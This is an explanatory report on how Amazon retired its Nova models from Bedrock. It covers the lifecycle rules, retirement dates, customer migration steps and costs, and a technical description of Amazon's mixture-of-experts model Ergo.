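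It accounts less well for what Amazon kept. If Amazon had given up on its models, it would hardly have released a new version of Sonic or put a new flagship at the centre of re:Invent. Those decisions make more sense if Amazon wanted to concentrate on fewer things, as it said. The timing also supports Amazon's account. Jassy put Abbeel in charge of FMR in December, and DeSantis was talking about one adaptable model soon afterwards, so the company's leaders had begun moving in this direction before the July cuts.

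The closure of the AGI Lab does not fit that account well. The lab specialised in agents, and Amazon's next flagship was a model for software engineering and agent work. If agents were the priority, one might expect Amazon to have moved the whole lab into FMR. It may have moved some of the staff, or decided that the two teams were doing the same work, but it has not said so. The lab was also much weaker than the group Amazon hired in 2024, because Luan and many of his colleagues had left.

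"Focus" is also too favorable a description of a plan that replaced another one so quickly. Prasad was still promoting the model factory in autumn 2025, and Amazon launched Omni that December. If the factory had produced a model that developers preferred to Claude or Gemini, Amazon would have had little reason to abandon it. Most likely, the broad strategy failed to produce a leading model, and new management responded by putting more of its resources into a single one.

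Amazon's total spending on its own models would show whether it was retreating. If spending fell in 2026, what was described as focus was partly budget cuts, but if it held steady or rose, Amazon was putting more money into each remaining model. Amazon does not publish the figure, and the release of Ergo does not settle the question, because the company could have built one strong model with a larger or smaller budget.

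## How does Bedrock retire a model, and when did each Nova model end?

A model on Bedrock starts as Active and becomes Legacy when its maker schedules it for retirement. It normally reaches its end of life (EOL) at least six months later, when AWS removes it. Amazon set 14 September 2026 as the end date for Premier and the first Sonic, and 30 September for Canvas and both versions of Reel. AWS later listed all of them as ended except Premier, whose page gave two contradictory dates, though it most likely ended on 14 September. The retirements alone don't show that Amazon was abandoning a kind of model, because AWS retires many other companies' models under the same rules. Sonic had a direct successor and Premier a partial one, but Canvas and Reel had none on general sale.

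### What changes when a model becomes Legacy

While a model is Active, its maker maintains it and fixes bugs. Customers can fine-tune it, if it allows fine-tuning, and can ask AWS to raise their usage quotas. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, a copy of an AWS article, explains that a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch and spends at least its last six months there as Legacy. The maker can therefore announce a model's retirement as early as six months after launch. Amazon both makes Nova and runs Bedrock, so it set the retirement dates and the rules.

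AWS tells customers about the change by email, in the Bedrock console and on the AWS Health Dashboard, a page of service notices. By default, the emails go to the account's main address and its operations, security and billing contacts, who may not be the people who built the application. Developers can also check the dates with a program, because Bedrock can return a model's status and its launch, Legacy and end-of-life times, according to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*.

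New customers cannot start using a Legacy model. Existing customers can continue, but may lose access if they don't call the model for 15 days. For example, a shop that used Canvas once a month for its catalogue could have lost access in April 2026, more than five months before the published end date. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide on an engineer's blog, notes that the rule can also affect a customer who has switched to another model and wants the old one as a fallback. To be safe, that customer would have to send the old model a request every few days.

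Customers also can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model or buy new Provisioned Throughput, which is capacity they reserve at an hourly rate instead of paying per token. They can keep using existing reservations and custom models they trained earlier, but AWS tells them to move that work elsewhere before the end date too.

AWS gave all four Nova models the full six months, but it has not always done so. According to its November schedule, five old Claude models became Legacy in the Mumbai Region on 10 October 2026 and were due to end there on 13 November, 34 days later. AWS doesn't give a reason. It had already announced end dates for the same models in other Regions, so some customers may have expected the change.

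### Extended access and higher prices

For models that end after 1 February 2026, AWS has added a phase called public extended access. It begins after a model has been Legacy for at least three months, and it lasts at least three more. During this phase the model's maker may raise the price, and AWS does not expect to approve requests for higher quotas. Customers with a private price agreement or Provisioned Throughput keep their existing terms.

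According to the price list on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, has cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens since it entered extended access on 1 December 2025. That is double its price when Amazon launched Nova a year earlier.

Amazon doesn't seem to have raised prices for the retiring Nova models. In May, AWS's schedule gave an extended access date for every listed model from other companies but for none of Amazon's. Premier's price had not gone up as of 8 September, six days before its end date, according to a check by the personal site guptadeepak.com.

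### What happens at the end of life

AWS removes a model on its end date "or soon after", so the model may keep working briefly past that date. After removal, only customers who have a private arrangement with the model's maker can use it.

Slides by the developer quiver (2025) about Bedrock retirements show a program sending "Hello!" to Claude 2.1 after AWS had removed the model. The request failed with a `ResourceNotFoundException` and the message "This model version has reached the end of its life."

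### The Nova dates

AWS listed these dates in its May schedule. The last column counts from 28 July, when Business Insider published its report:

| Model | Became Legacy | End of life | Notice | Time left on 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 185 days | 48 days |
| Sonic (first version) | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 185 days | 48 days |
| Canvas | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days | 64 days |
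| Reel (`v1:0` and `v1:1`) | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days | 64 days |

Amazon gave Canvas and Reel exactly six months and the other two models one day more. It may have added the day only to avoid removing them on 13 September, a Sunday.

Customers who first heard of the retirements from the press had already lost most of the notice period. About a quarter of it was left for Premier and about a third for Canvas and Reel. New customers had been unable to adopt any of the four models since March, so the report came too late to warn anyone against choosing them.

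Premier had the shortest life of the four, ending 502 days after launch. It was on general sale for 317 days before it became Legacy. Sonic lasted about 17 months and Canvas almost 22. All four were on Bedrock for longer than the 12-month minimum.

### When did Premier end?

AWS's page for Premier listed the end date as 14 September 2026 but also listed the end of life as "no sooner than" 31 October 2026. Guptadeepak.com had noted the contradiction by 8 September. A customer who relied on the later date would have planned for almost seven weeks of service beyond the 14 September end date.

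The October date is almost certainly a mistake. In April, the page had only the September date. AWS later added a "no sooner than" line, as it did for other models. On AWS's pages for Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, the date in that line is one year after launch, which matches the 12-month minimum. Premier's page gives its launch date as 31 October 2025, and a year after that is 31 October 2026. But AWS had announced Premier's general availability on 30 April 2025, so the minimum ran out on 30 April 2026 and AWS was free to remove the model in September.

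The source of the wrong launch date is unclear. OpenRouter also gives 31 October 2025 as the release date. The two dates may come from the same source, or OpenRouter may have begun offering the model that day.

It is harder to confirm that AWS removed Premier on time. On 23 September, nine days after Premier's end date, its page still described it as Legacy. On 4 November, AWS's table of ended models included Canvas, both versions of Reel, and Sonic, but Premier was in neither that table nor the table of coming retirements. Its absence from the table of ended models is weak evidence that it was still available, because AWS also left out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Titan Image Generator G1 v2, an older Amazon model, which were both due to end in June. But if Amazon had postponed Premier's retirement, the model should have been in the table of coming retirements.

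By mid-November, at least one large customer, OpenRouter, could not reach Premier. On 18 November, OpenRouter showed 0% uptime for the model over the previous three days. A general fault in its connection to Bedrock is an unlikely explanation, because eight days later it showed 100% uptime for the original Nova Lite, and Bedrock was its only host for both models. But OpenRouter might have lost access earlier through the 15-day rule, and the result would look the same whether Premier had ended in September or October.

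Premier therefore probably ended on 14 September or soon after. AWS consistently gave that date from the spring onwards, and the later date has a simple explanation. But AWS had not confirmed the September date in its tables by early November, so it is less certain than the dates for the other three models.

### Replacement or withdrawal?

A company may retire a model because it has a better one for the same job or because it no longer wants to offer that kind of model. AWS's schedule doesn't show which reason applies. On 4 November, it listed upcoming retirements for 40 models from 13 companies, none of them Amazon. Of these models, 26 had become Legacy on 30 September, the day Canvas and Reel ended.

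The list includes companies that are still building models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became Legacy in April 2026 and ended in October, a month after Premier did, while Anthropic kept releasing new versions of Claude. Premier's short time as an Active model was not unusual either. Anthropic moved Claude Opus 4 to Legacy on 1 October 2025, less than five months after the date in its model ID, though it gave customers eight more months to leave.

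A better test is whether Amazon had a newer model generally available that could do the same job when the old one ended. Sonic clearly meets this test because Nova 2 Sonic had been generally available since December 2025, three months before the original became Legacy, and AWS offered it in every Region where the original was available.

Premier's replacement was less clear because its natural successor, Nova 2 Pro, was still in preview when Premier became Legacy. AWS instead directed Premier's customers to Nova 2 Lite, which it had introduced for "everyday workloads". AWS published this advice five days after Premier became Legacy, in an article also available as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The article advised customers to test Lite with extended thinking turned on to make sure the quality was good enough for their work.

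AWS News Feed's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a summary of the same article, repeats Amazon's claim that Lite costs a seventh as much as Premier. The figure is reasonable for jobs with much more input than output, since Lite's input tokens cost about an eighth as much as Premier's and its output tokens a fifth as much. Extended thinking may reduce the saving.

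Nova 2 Lite could replace Premier for most uses, although it was lower in the range. It had the same context window of a million tokens and did better on most of Amazon's tests. But Amazon had presented Premier as its top-tier text model, and it no longer had one of its own on general sale. Ergo filled that gap for software engineering and agent work when it arrived on 1 December, 78 days after Premier's end date.

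Canvas had no such replacement. The closest was Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon had released only as a preview. AWS had set an end date of 30 June for the older Titan Image Generator, but still listed it among Amazon's models on Bedrock in August. If AWS retired Titan on schedule, Amazon had no image generator of its own generally available on Bedrock after September.

Amazon never released a second version of Reel, and Omni could accept video but not produce it, so Amazon offered Reel's customers nothing comparable. eWeek noted in July that the Nova products Amazon planned to keep developing were not direct replacements for every affected use.

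Amazon therefore withdrew Canvas and Reel without replacing them, unlike Sonic. On 30 March, when it scheduled Canvas for retirement, Amazon may not yet have decided to leave image generation. Omni was less than four months old, and Amazon may still have expected to put it on general sale before September. If so, Canvas's retirement began as a normal replacement and became a withdrawal only when Omni lost its priority. Amazon had announced no possible successor to Reel, so the March notice is stronger evidence that it had already decided to stop offering video generation.

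### The rules for newer models

AWS introduced a new policy for models launched on Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026. Most still get six months' notice before they are retired, but some get only 45 days. Each model's page gives its notice period and, in most cases, the earliest date AWS could retire it. This date replaces the general promise that a model would stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months.

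One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's retirement terms, which include exceptions to the notice period for safety or compliance. AWS sets no minimum time for the model to stay on Bedrock. The 15-day rule and the bans on new Provisioned Throughput and fine-tuning still apply to Legacy models generally. AWS no longer mentions extended access, so the new policy doesn't provide for a price rise before the end date, but it doesn't rule one out.

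With the shorter notice period of 45 days, Amazon could have waited until 31 July to tell Premier users and until 16 August to tell Canvas and Reel users. Business Insider's report would have come out before either notice.

Nova models launched before 7 September keep the old terms, including six months' notice. Ergo launched in December, so the new policy applies to it, and customers who plan to build on it through Bedrock need to check which notice period applies.

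## What did the retirements require of customers?

Customers of the first Sonic had the easiest move, because Nova 2 Sonic did the same job. Premier's customers could switch to Nova 2 Lite, which was cheaper and did better in most of Amazon's tests, but they had to check it on their own work and adjust their code. Customers of Canvas and Reel had to switch to other companies' models, and anyone who had fine-tuned Canvas had to start again. Customers couldn't move to Ergo in September, because it came out 78 days after Premier's scheduled end. It also takes in and produces only text, according to LLMBase's *Amazon AI Models*, so it couldn't have replaced Canvas or Reel. The scale of the disruption is unknown.

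### Text and documents on Premier

In its migration guide, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, AWS tells Premier's customers to consider Nova 2 Lite, "especially for agentic and tool use workloads". Lite can write about 65,000 tokens in one response, compared with Premier's 25,000, so a customer who had split long reports into parts could stop. Its knowledge cutoff is October 2025, a year later than Premier's.

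Lite was still the lower-tier model, and the guide gives little help with moving complex work to it. The guide has only one paragraph for Premier's customers, and its closing checklist covers only moves from the original Lite and Pro.

For the hardest work, a customer could choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company on Bedrock, but needed to check how long it would remain available. According to AWS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became Legacy on 8 October, 24 days after Premier's end date, and will end in April 2027. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking became Legacy on 30 September and will end in March. A team that had just moved from Premier to one of these would have had to start planning a second migration within weeks.

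### Distillation from Premier

Customers who had already used Premier as a teacher kept most of the benefit, because their students were versions of Pro, Lite and Micro, which are all still on sale. But they could no longer train new students on new answers from Premier, for example when their products or rules changed.

Amazon now recommends Nova Pro as the teacher model. Pro can train Lite and Micro, but it can't replace a stronger model for training Pro itself, which was the only case for which AWS had published a measured gain. A company that expected to train more student models therefore had good reason to collect Premier's answers before 14 September, since saved answers still work as training examples after Premier is no longer available.

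### Images on Canvas

The obvious replacements came from Stability AI, a company that makes image models. AWS's *Models at a glance*, in a version from November, lists 16 of its models on Bedrock. Three generate images from a description, and the others mostly edit, enlarge or restyle existing ones. Bedrock had offered nine of the editing tools for a year before Canvas ended, according to AWS's *Stability AI Image Services now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Between them, the Stability models cover most of what Canvas did:

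| What Canvas did | Nearest Stability AI models |
|---|---|
| Generate an image from a description | Stable Image Ultra, Stable Image Core, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Repaint part of an image | Inpaint, Search and Replace |
| Extend an image beyond its edges | Outpaint |
| Remove a background | Remove Background |
| Imitate the style of a picture | Style Guide, Style Transfer |
| Imitate the layout of a picture | Control Structure, Control Sketch |
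| Follow a list of exact colours | No direct match |
| Show clothes on a person (virtual try-on) | No direct match |

Canvas generated and edited pictures with one model, while Bedrock offers each Stability tool as a separate model. An application that generated a picture, removed its background and extended its edges would now need three. This was probably a bigger problem for customers than picture quality, because in Amazon's own 2024 tests Canvas followed prompts only slightly better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did.

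Nova 2 Omni made much better pictures than Canvas, but few Canvas customers would have paid Nova Forge's annual fee for a preview with an uncertain future.

### Video on Reel

Luma AI's Ray2 is the only video generator on AWS's November list apart from Reel, which AWS had not yet removed. Ray2 makes five- or nine-second clips at 540p or 720p, according to AWS's *Luma AI's Ray2 visual AI model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). AWS's *Image-to-video generation support for Luma AI's Ray2 now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) explains that it can also turn a still picture into a video. Ray2 is therefore a fair match for Reel's original six-second clips, but Amazon had planned to let Reel make videos of up to two minutes. A customer who wanted that length would have to join many Ray2 clips and keep the people and objects consistent across them.

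Reel ran in Northern Virginia, Ireland and Tokyo, but AWS launched Ray2 only in its Oregon Region. Unless AWS has since added Regions, a company that must keep its data in Europe cannot use Ray2 on Bedrock.

Ray2 may also have been a poor choice for customers who had picked Reel to save money. Two customers who reviewed Ray2 on AWS Marketplace (2025) complained about its price. One called it among the best video models available, and the other found its output mediocre. Two reviews are very little evidence, and both date from well before Reel's retirement.

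Neither AWS's retirement tables nor its migration guide names a replacement for Canvas or Reel. The guide covers only text models.

### Speech on the first Sonic

Nova 2 Sonic directly replaced its predecessor, supporting more languages and calling other programs much more accurately. Its new "polyglot" voices can each speak several languages, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025), so a caller who switches from English to Spanish can keep hearing the same voice. However, Artificial Analysis' separate tests of the two models suggest that the newer one took longer to reply.

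A customer who tested Nova 2 Sonic early would have had to test it again, because Amazon changed the model during the notice period. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* (2026) reports that a March update cut the typical delay by 150 milliseconds and made the model better at judging whose turn it is to speak on telephone-quality audio. It also reports that a May update reduced cases where the model said something other than the intended text, such as a wrong digit in a phone number, by 88% on Amazon's internal data. AWS installed the May update automatically between 21 and 28 May under the same model ID, so the model's behaviour could change even if the customer changed nothing.

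Nova 2.5 Sonic was on sale by 22 October, but it may not have been available when the first Sonic ended in September.

### Models that customers had fine-tuned

Customers had been able to fine-tune Canvas since April 2025, for example to make pictures in a brand's own style (AWS, *Amazon Nova Canvas now supports fine-tuning*, 2025). They ran their fine-tuned models on reserved capacity, which AWS stopped selling for Canvas on 30 March. A company that let its reservation lapse in May, for example, might have lost the use of its custom model four months before Canvas ended.

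The company would still have its training pictures but would need another model to train on them. Stability's Style Guide copies the look of a reference image, which may be enough for a simple brand style. It is less likely to reproduce a particular product accurately from every angle. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is open-weight, so a company with the right staff could fine-tune it on its own machines.

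Customers did not have to move their custom versions of Micro, Lite and Pro. Those who preferred a newer base model could fine-tune Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock or SageMaker, according to AWS.

### Moving an application, step by step

Suppose a company uses Premier to read supplier contracts and list their renewal dates. It would start by searching its code, settings and usage logs for Premier's ID. According to AWS, Premier had two IDs, `amazon.nova-premier-v1:0` and the same ID with `us.` in front. The second let AWS send a request to any of three US Regions, and a search for settings that begin with `amazon` would miss it. The company could also easily overlook an application that uses Premier only as a fallback when another model is busy.

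The company then builds a test set from real requests and the answers it wants. AWS's article on the model lifecycle, another HKU SPACE AI Hub repost, advises customers to include unusual and complex inputs. In this case, those might be scanned pages, contracts that give two possible dates and contracts that never renew. The company should also save Premier's answers to compare with the new model's, because it can't produce them after the end date.

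If a customer tests the new model on 200 contracts and it gets 90% right, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, by the formula Amazon used for its own benchmarks. A test that small would expose a serious problem but might miss a drop in accuracy of two or three points.

Next come the changes to the code. If extended thinking stays off, changing the model ID may be enough. With thinking on, the guide's instructions imply several more changes:

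- **Time limits.** AWS's Python software stops waiting for a reply after 60 seconds by default, but a request with extended thinking can take up to 60 minutes.
- **Settings.** At the high level of thinking, Nova 2 Lite rejects any request that limits the length of the answer or adjusts its randomness. The company therefore cannot use its usual length limit to cap the cost of one request.
- **Reading the reply.** The reply contains an extra part for the model's reasoning, which comes before the answer. Code that reads only the first part, as AWS's own basic example does, would not find the answer.
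- **Tools.** The built-in web search and code interpreter need extra permissions, and the search works only in US Regions. The company must also test that the model calls the company's own programs correctly.

The prompts may need work too. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* warns that a new model may format its answers differently without causing an error, so the problem may first show up when a customer reports it or another program can't read the result. For example, the new model might get every renewal date right but write "1 March 2027" where the company's calendar program needs "2027-03-01".

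AWS has measured how much better prompts can help. AWS News Feed (2025) summarises a test in which AWS staff moved three tasks to Nova and improved the prompts with Bedrock's automatic prompt rewriter and DSPy, a programming framework that tries different prompts and scores them on the customer's own examples. Accuracy at summarising rose from 77.75% to 87.75%, and accuracy at sorting text into categories improved to 87.5%. On answering questions, a score for how closely the answers matched the meaning of reference answers rose from 52.71 to 57.15.

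The test dates from April 2025, before Nova 2, and covers only three tasks, so it can't predict the gain for a Premier customer. But a ten-point difference is large enough to change a decision. A company that tries a new model only with its old prompts could easily reject a suitable replacement. It could also accept an unsuitable one if it tunes its prompts on the same contracts it uses for the final comparison, so it should keep some contracts out of the tuning. In May 2026, while the Nova notice periods were running, AWS released a Bedrock tool for optimising prompts and migrating between models.

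Once the prompts are ready, the company compares the two models on quality, delay and cost. A program can check renewal dates exactly. AWS suggests having another language model judge answers with no single correct wording, such as summaries, and having people check high-stakes work. It recommends starting with thinking set to low and raising it only if necessary. It suggests medium for programming and for agents that use several tools, and high for advanced mathematics and science.

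In the last test, called shadow testing, the application sends each live request to both models but shows users only Premier's answer. This is safe for reading contracts, but an agent needs more care because a shadow copy that can place orders or send emails would duplicate those actions. The company can then give the new model a small share of real users, raise the share gradually and watch for complaints. Before it switches completely, it should check that its quota for the new model covers the full workload.

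AWS tells customers to keep the ability to switch back to their old model, which Premier customers could do only until its end date. A company that wanted to use its replacement live for a month with Premier as a backup had to finish switching by mid-August, about two weeks after Business Insider's report.

### What the move did to the bill

A customer sending 100 million input tokens a month and receiving 20 million output tokens would have paid $500 a month for Premier, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. The same usage would cost $80 on Nova 2 Lite, at the migration guide's prices of $0.30 and $2.50. It would cost $160 on Ergo, which *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* lists at $1 and $3 on Bedrock.

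| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill | Bill if the model writes three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | $250 | $250 | $500 | – |
| Nova 2 Lite | $30 | $50 | $80 | $180 |
| Ergo | $100 | $60 | $160 | $280 |

With equal token counts, Nova 2 Lite costs 84% less than Premier and Ergo 68% less, but actual counts can differ between models. Customers can't see Nova 2 Lite's reasoning, but AWS charges for it as output, and Ergo is a reasoning model too. Models also divide the same text into tokens differently, and some produce longer answers than others. An agent that takes more steps to finish a task also sends more input.

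The saving would disappear if the bill reached $500. For that to happen, Nova 2 Lite would have to generate 188 million output tokens, more than nine times as many as Premier, and Ergo about 133 million. Lite and Ergo are much closer to each other in cost. If Ergo's output stayed at 20 million tokens, Lite would cost more than Ergo once it generated more than 52 million.

Caching, which lowers the price of text that a customer sends repeatedly, also affects the comparison. AWS charges $0.03 per million cached input tokens for both Lite and Ergo, and charged $0.625 for Premier. If 80 million of the 100 million input tokens came from the cache, the monthly bills would be about $350 for Premier, $58 for Lite and $82 for Ergo. Ergo would cost $24 a month more than Lite, compared with $80 more without caching. Some customers could not get the full discount, because AWS limits caching on Nova models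 to 20,000 tokens.

The bill also doesn't include the cost of moving. At this volume, switching to Lite saves about $5,000 a year, and a week or two of an engineer's time could cost that much. A large customer would recover that cost quickly, but a small one with a complicated application might have saved nothing in the first year.

### What customers have reported

AWS's migration guide includes three success stories about Nova 2 Lite. Siemens used it for its global search service and cut costs by 70% compared with its previous language model, which the guide does not name. The security company Trellix classified threats 39% more accurately and got answers that were 3.4 times more detailed. The extra detail may be useful to a security team, but it probably means paying for more output tokens. AWS Transform, Amazon's own service for modernising old software, called its tools up to 60% more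 efficiently. None of the three stories is about leaving Premier, and AWS chose them to encourage customers to switch.

The retirements also affected people who were not AWS customers. EmpirioLabs, a company that resells access to AI models, sold Canvas through its own API. Its page for the model, *Amazon Nova Canvas*, warned that requests would fail after 30 September and told users to move to "a successor model", although Amazon had none on general sale. AWS sends retirement notices only to its own account holders, so a reseller's users depended on the reseller to pass on the warning.

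## What is Ergo, and how does it work?

Ergo is a large language model for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. It still needs at least 626 gigabytes of memory for its weights, so most customers will rent it. On Bedrock, it generates more than 400 tokens per second, or up to 2,200 on a new chip system still in limited preview. The licence lets companies use, change and sell the model, but large companies that want to host it for others need a separate agreement with Amazon.

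### What Amazon released

Amazon calls Ergo an "agentic reasoning model". It can work through many steps without help, check its own results and stop when the task is complete. An engineer might give it a design document and get back a working feature. A legal team might have it check contracts against a company policy.

In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo used a 31-word prompt to create a web page where a person can play a full game of chess against the computer. The program handled castling, en passant and the various kinds of draw. Its move generator also matched the standard results for perft, a test that counts every legal sequence of moves to a given depth. In another demonstration, Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email. Amazon picked these examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

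Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon built from scratch, Gillin reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026). Amazon made it available on Bedrock, on Hugging Face, and in Kiro, Amazon's programming environment for working with AI agents, according to Millward.

Ergo's context window is 1,048,576 tokens, and a single response can run to 128,000, about five times Premier's limit. But TrustList's *Ergo*, a directory entry based on Amazon's announcement and model card, notes that the model reads only text and does not accept images, screenshots or diagrams. That is a handicap for some programming work. An agent building a website with Ergo can read the page's code, but it can't see that a button covers half the text on the finished page. Premier, though a weaker model, accepted pictures and video.

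Language may be another limit. Amazon tags Ergo only as English on Hugging Face, whereas the training data for the first Nova text models covered more than 200 languages. Ergo may still work in other languages, but a company that works in German or Japanese should test it before relying on it.

### Mixture of experts, step by step

Ergo is a transformer, like the Nova text models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network, which usually contains most of the layer's parameters.

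A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Ergo has 256 "routed" experts, of which it uses 8 at a time, and one shared expert that it always uses. TrustList gives these numbers, and so do Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, an analysis of the chips and models that Amazon announced at re:Invent. In a typical model of this kind, each token goes through the following steps:

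1. A small network called the router scores all 256 experts for this token.
2. The program selects the eight with the highest scores.
3. Those eight experts and the shared expert each process the token.
4. The program adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.
5. The token moves to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, the result of steps 3 and 4 is:

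*S*(*x*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*x*)

Here *S* is the shared expert, *E*₁ to *E*₈ are the chosen experts, and *g*₁ to *g*₈ are the weights based on the router's scores. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, so the model can process different tokens very differently.

The word "expert" is a little misleading, because the router and the experts learn together during training, and the resulting division of work often has no simple description. Developers don't normally assign one expert to law and another to Python.

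Eight experts out of 256 is only 3%, but Ergo uses 5% of its parameters for each token. The rest of the active parameters belong to the shared expert and to parts that every token needs, such as attention. A rough calculation shows how large those parts are. Let *e* be the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, and *r* the size of everything outside the experts, both in billions of parameters. If the shared expert is the same size as the others, then:

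257*e* + *r* = 1,100

9*e* + *r* = 55

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 248*e* = 1,045, so *e* is about 4.2 and *r* is about 17. By this estimate, the nine active experts account for about 38 billion of the 55 billion active parameters.

A language model does roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Ergo therefore needs about 110 billion calculations per token, compared with 2.2 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. It doesn't reduce memory use similarly, because the next token might require any of the 256 experts and the host has to keep them all ready.

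### A conservative design

Xie and colleagues called the architecture "very conservative" and found no innovations in it from after DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. They meant this partly as praise, and approved of FMR's decision to focus on its data instead of fashionable designs. Caution also made sense because a failed training run at this scale wastes a lot of time and computing power, and Ergo was FMR's first model, as Faisal reported in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026).

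Ergo uses an established technique to reduce the memory its long context window needs. In three of every four layers, attention covers only a recent stretch of text, called a sliding window, while the fourth layer covers the whole context. Attention relies on a stored record of earlier tokens, and in the sliding-window layers that record stops growing once the window is full. For a very long document, this reduces the total record by almost three quarters. Ergo also uses grouped-query attention, which shrinks the record further by having several parts of the attention mechanism share the same stored data.

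Xie and colleagues picked out two less common choices. Each expert needs a simple mathematical function between its main calculations. Most open models use one called SwiGLU, while Ergo uses ReLU²:

ReLU²(*x*) = max(0, *x*)²

ReLU² turns an input of 3 into 9 and an input of −2 into 0. It needs fewer parameters and less computation than SwiGLU. It also produces many exact zeros, which well-written software can skip. Xie and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model that used it.

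The second choice concerns stability. Each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole model, and training can become unstable if the numbers in that total grow from layer to layer. Adding two uncorrelated signals of equal variance doubles the variance, but multiplying them first by weights *a* and *b*, with *a*² + *b*² = 1, keeps the variance the same. Ergo has a gate designed to do this. The gate and the model's frequent rescaling of its internal numbers help keep training stable. Xie and colleagues add that the rescaling makes the finished model easier to compress.

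### What is known about the training

Much less is known about how Amazon trained Ergo. Launch coverage includes neither the number of training tokens nor the sources of the data. Amazon does disclose that it built a set of test tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design, and kept their data out of training so that Ergo could not have seen the answers.

Outsiders can't calculate how much computing power Amazon used for training without knowing the number of tokens. As a rule of thumb, training a mixture-of-experts model takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. Each trillion training tokens would have taken about 3.3 × 10²³ calculations, a twentieth of what a dense model with 1.1 trillion parameters would need.

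Ergo's post-training is also unclear, because Amazon has not described it in detail. It very likely included reinforcement learning, which developers often use to teach a model to check its work and finish long tasks, since Amazon already offered tools for this in Nova Forge and used the method for Nova Act.

Mzekandaba reported that Amazon said it had co-designed Ergo with Trainium3SR and built the model using it. Trainium3SR is a system for inference, which means running a finished model, so the statement probably refers to how Ergo runs and not to its main training. The statement fits DeSantis's argument that Amazon should design models and chips together, but it doesn't show whether Amazon trained Ergo on Trainium, on Nvidia chips or on both, as it had with the first Nova models.

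### How much memory Ergo needs

Amazon published the weights in three formats, which differ in how precisely they store each parameter:

| Format | Size of the weights | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.22 terabytes | 16 |
| MXFP8 | 1.17 terabytes | 8.4 |
| MXFP4 | 626 gigabytes | 4.5 |

In the first row, each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so 1.11 trillion parameters take up 2.22 terabytes. The averages in the other rows are slightly above 8 and 4 bits because these formats also store scaling factors, each shared by a group of parameters, and some parts of the model probably remain at higher precision.

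Hugging Face automatically labels Ergo as a model with 598 billion parameters, which is lower than Amazon's figure, most likely because the website undercounts the 4-bit version. That version packs two parameters into each byte, and the website probably counts each pair as one.

Even the smallest version is far too large for a personal computer. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 such cards. The guide for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, specifies at least four Nvidia GB300 chips or eight B200s, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Either set has well over a terabyte of memory. The model needs the extra space to store records of the text it is processing, particularly when several people send long documents at once. The 16-bit version's weights alone would take up nearly all the memory of eight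 GB300s.

Software was also an obstacle at first. On 2 December, only a pre-release version of vLLM, the main alternative to SGLang, could run Ergo, and llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, didn't support it at all. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy Ergo would be to run elsewhere, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) said the model's size would probably make it difficult to run on a company's own premises.

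For most customers, it would also be a poor way to save money. Suppose a suitable server costs $40 an hour to rent. For the same $40, Bedrock would process 10 million input tokens and generate 10 million output tokens. To break even with that mix, a customer would have to generate almost 2,800 output tokens every second, day and night. A software company with thousands of engineers might do that, but a firm that needs an agent only during office hours would not.

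Privacy is a better reason to run Ergo outside Bedrock. KIberblick reports that Bedrock does not store customers' Ergo data or use it for training. But in EU Regions such as Frankfurt, Ergo is available only through global routing, so AWS may process a request in a data centre anywhere in the world. A European company that must keep its data in the EU would therefore have to run Ergo itself or find a European host.

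### Why Ergo is fast

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt. Because all the prompt's tokens are already available, a chip can work on many of them at once, and its speed depends mainly on how many calculations it can do. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model must produce them in order, and the chip must read the active parameters from memory again for each one. Those reads take longer than the calculations, so the chip spends most of this stage waiting for data.

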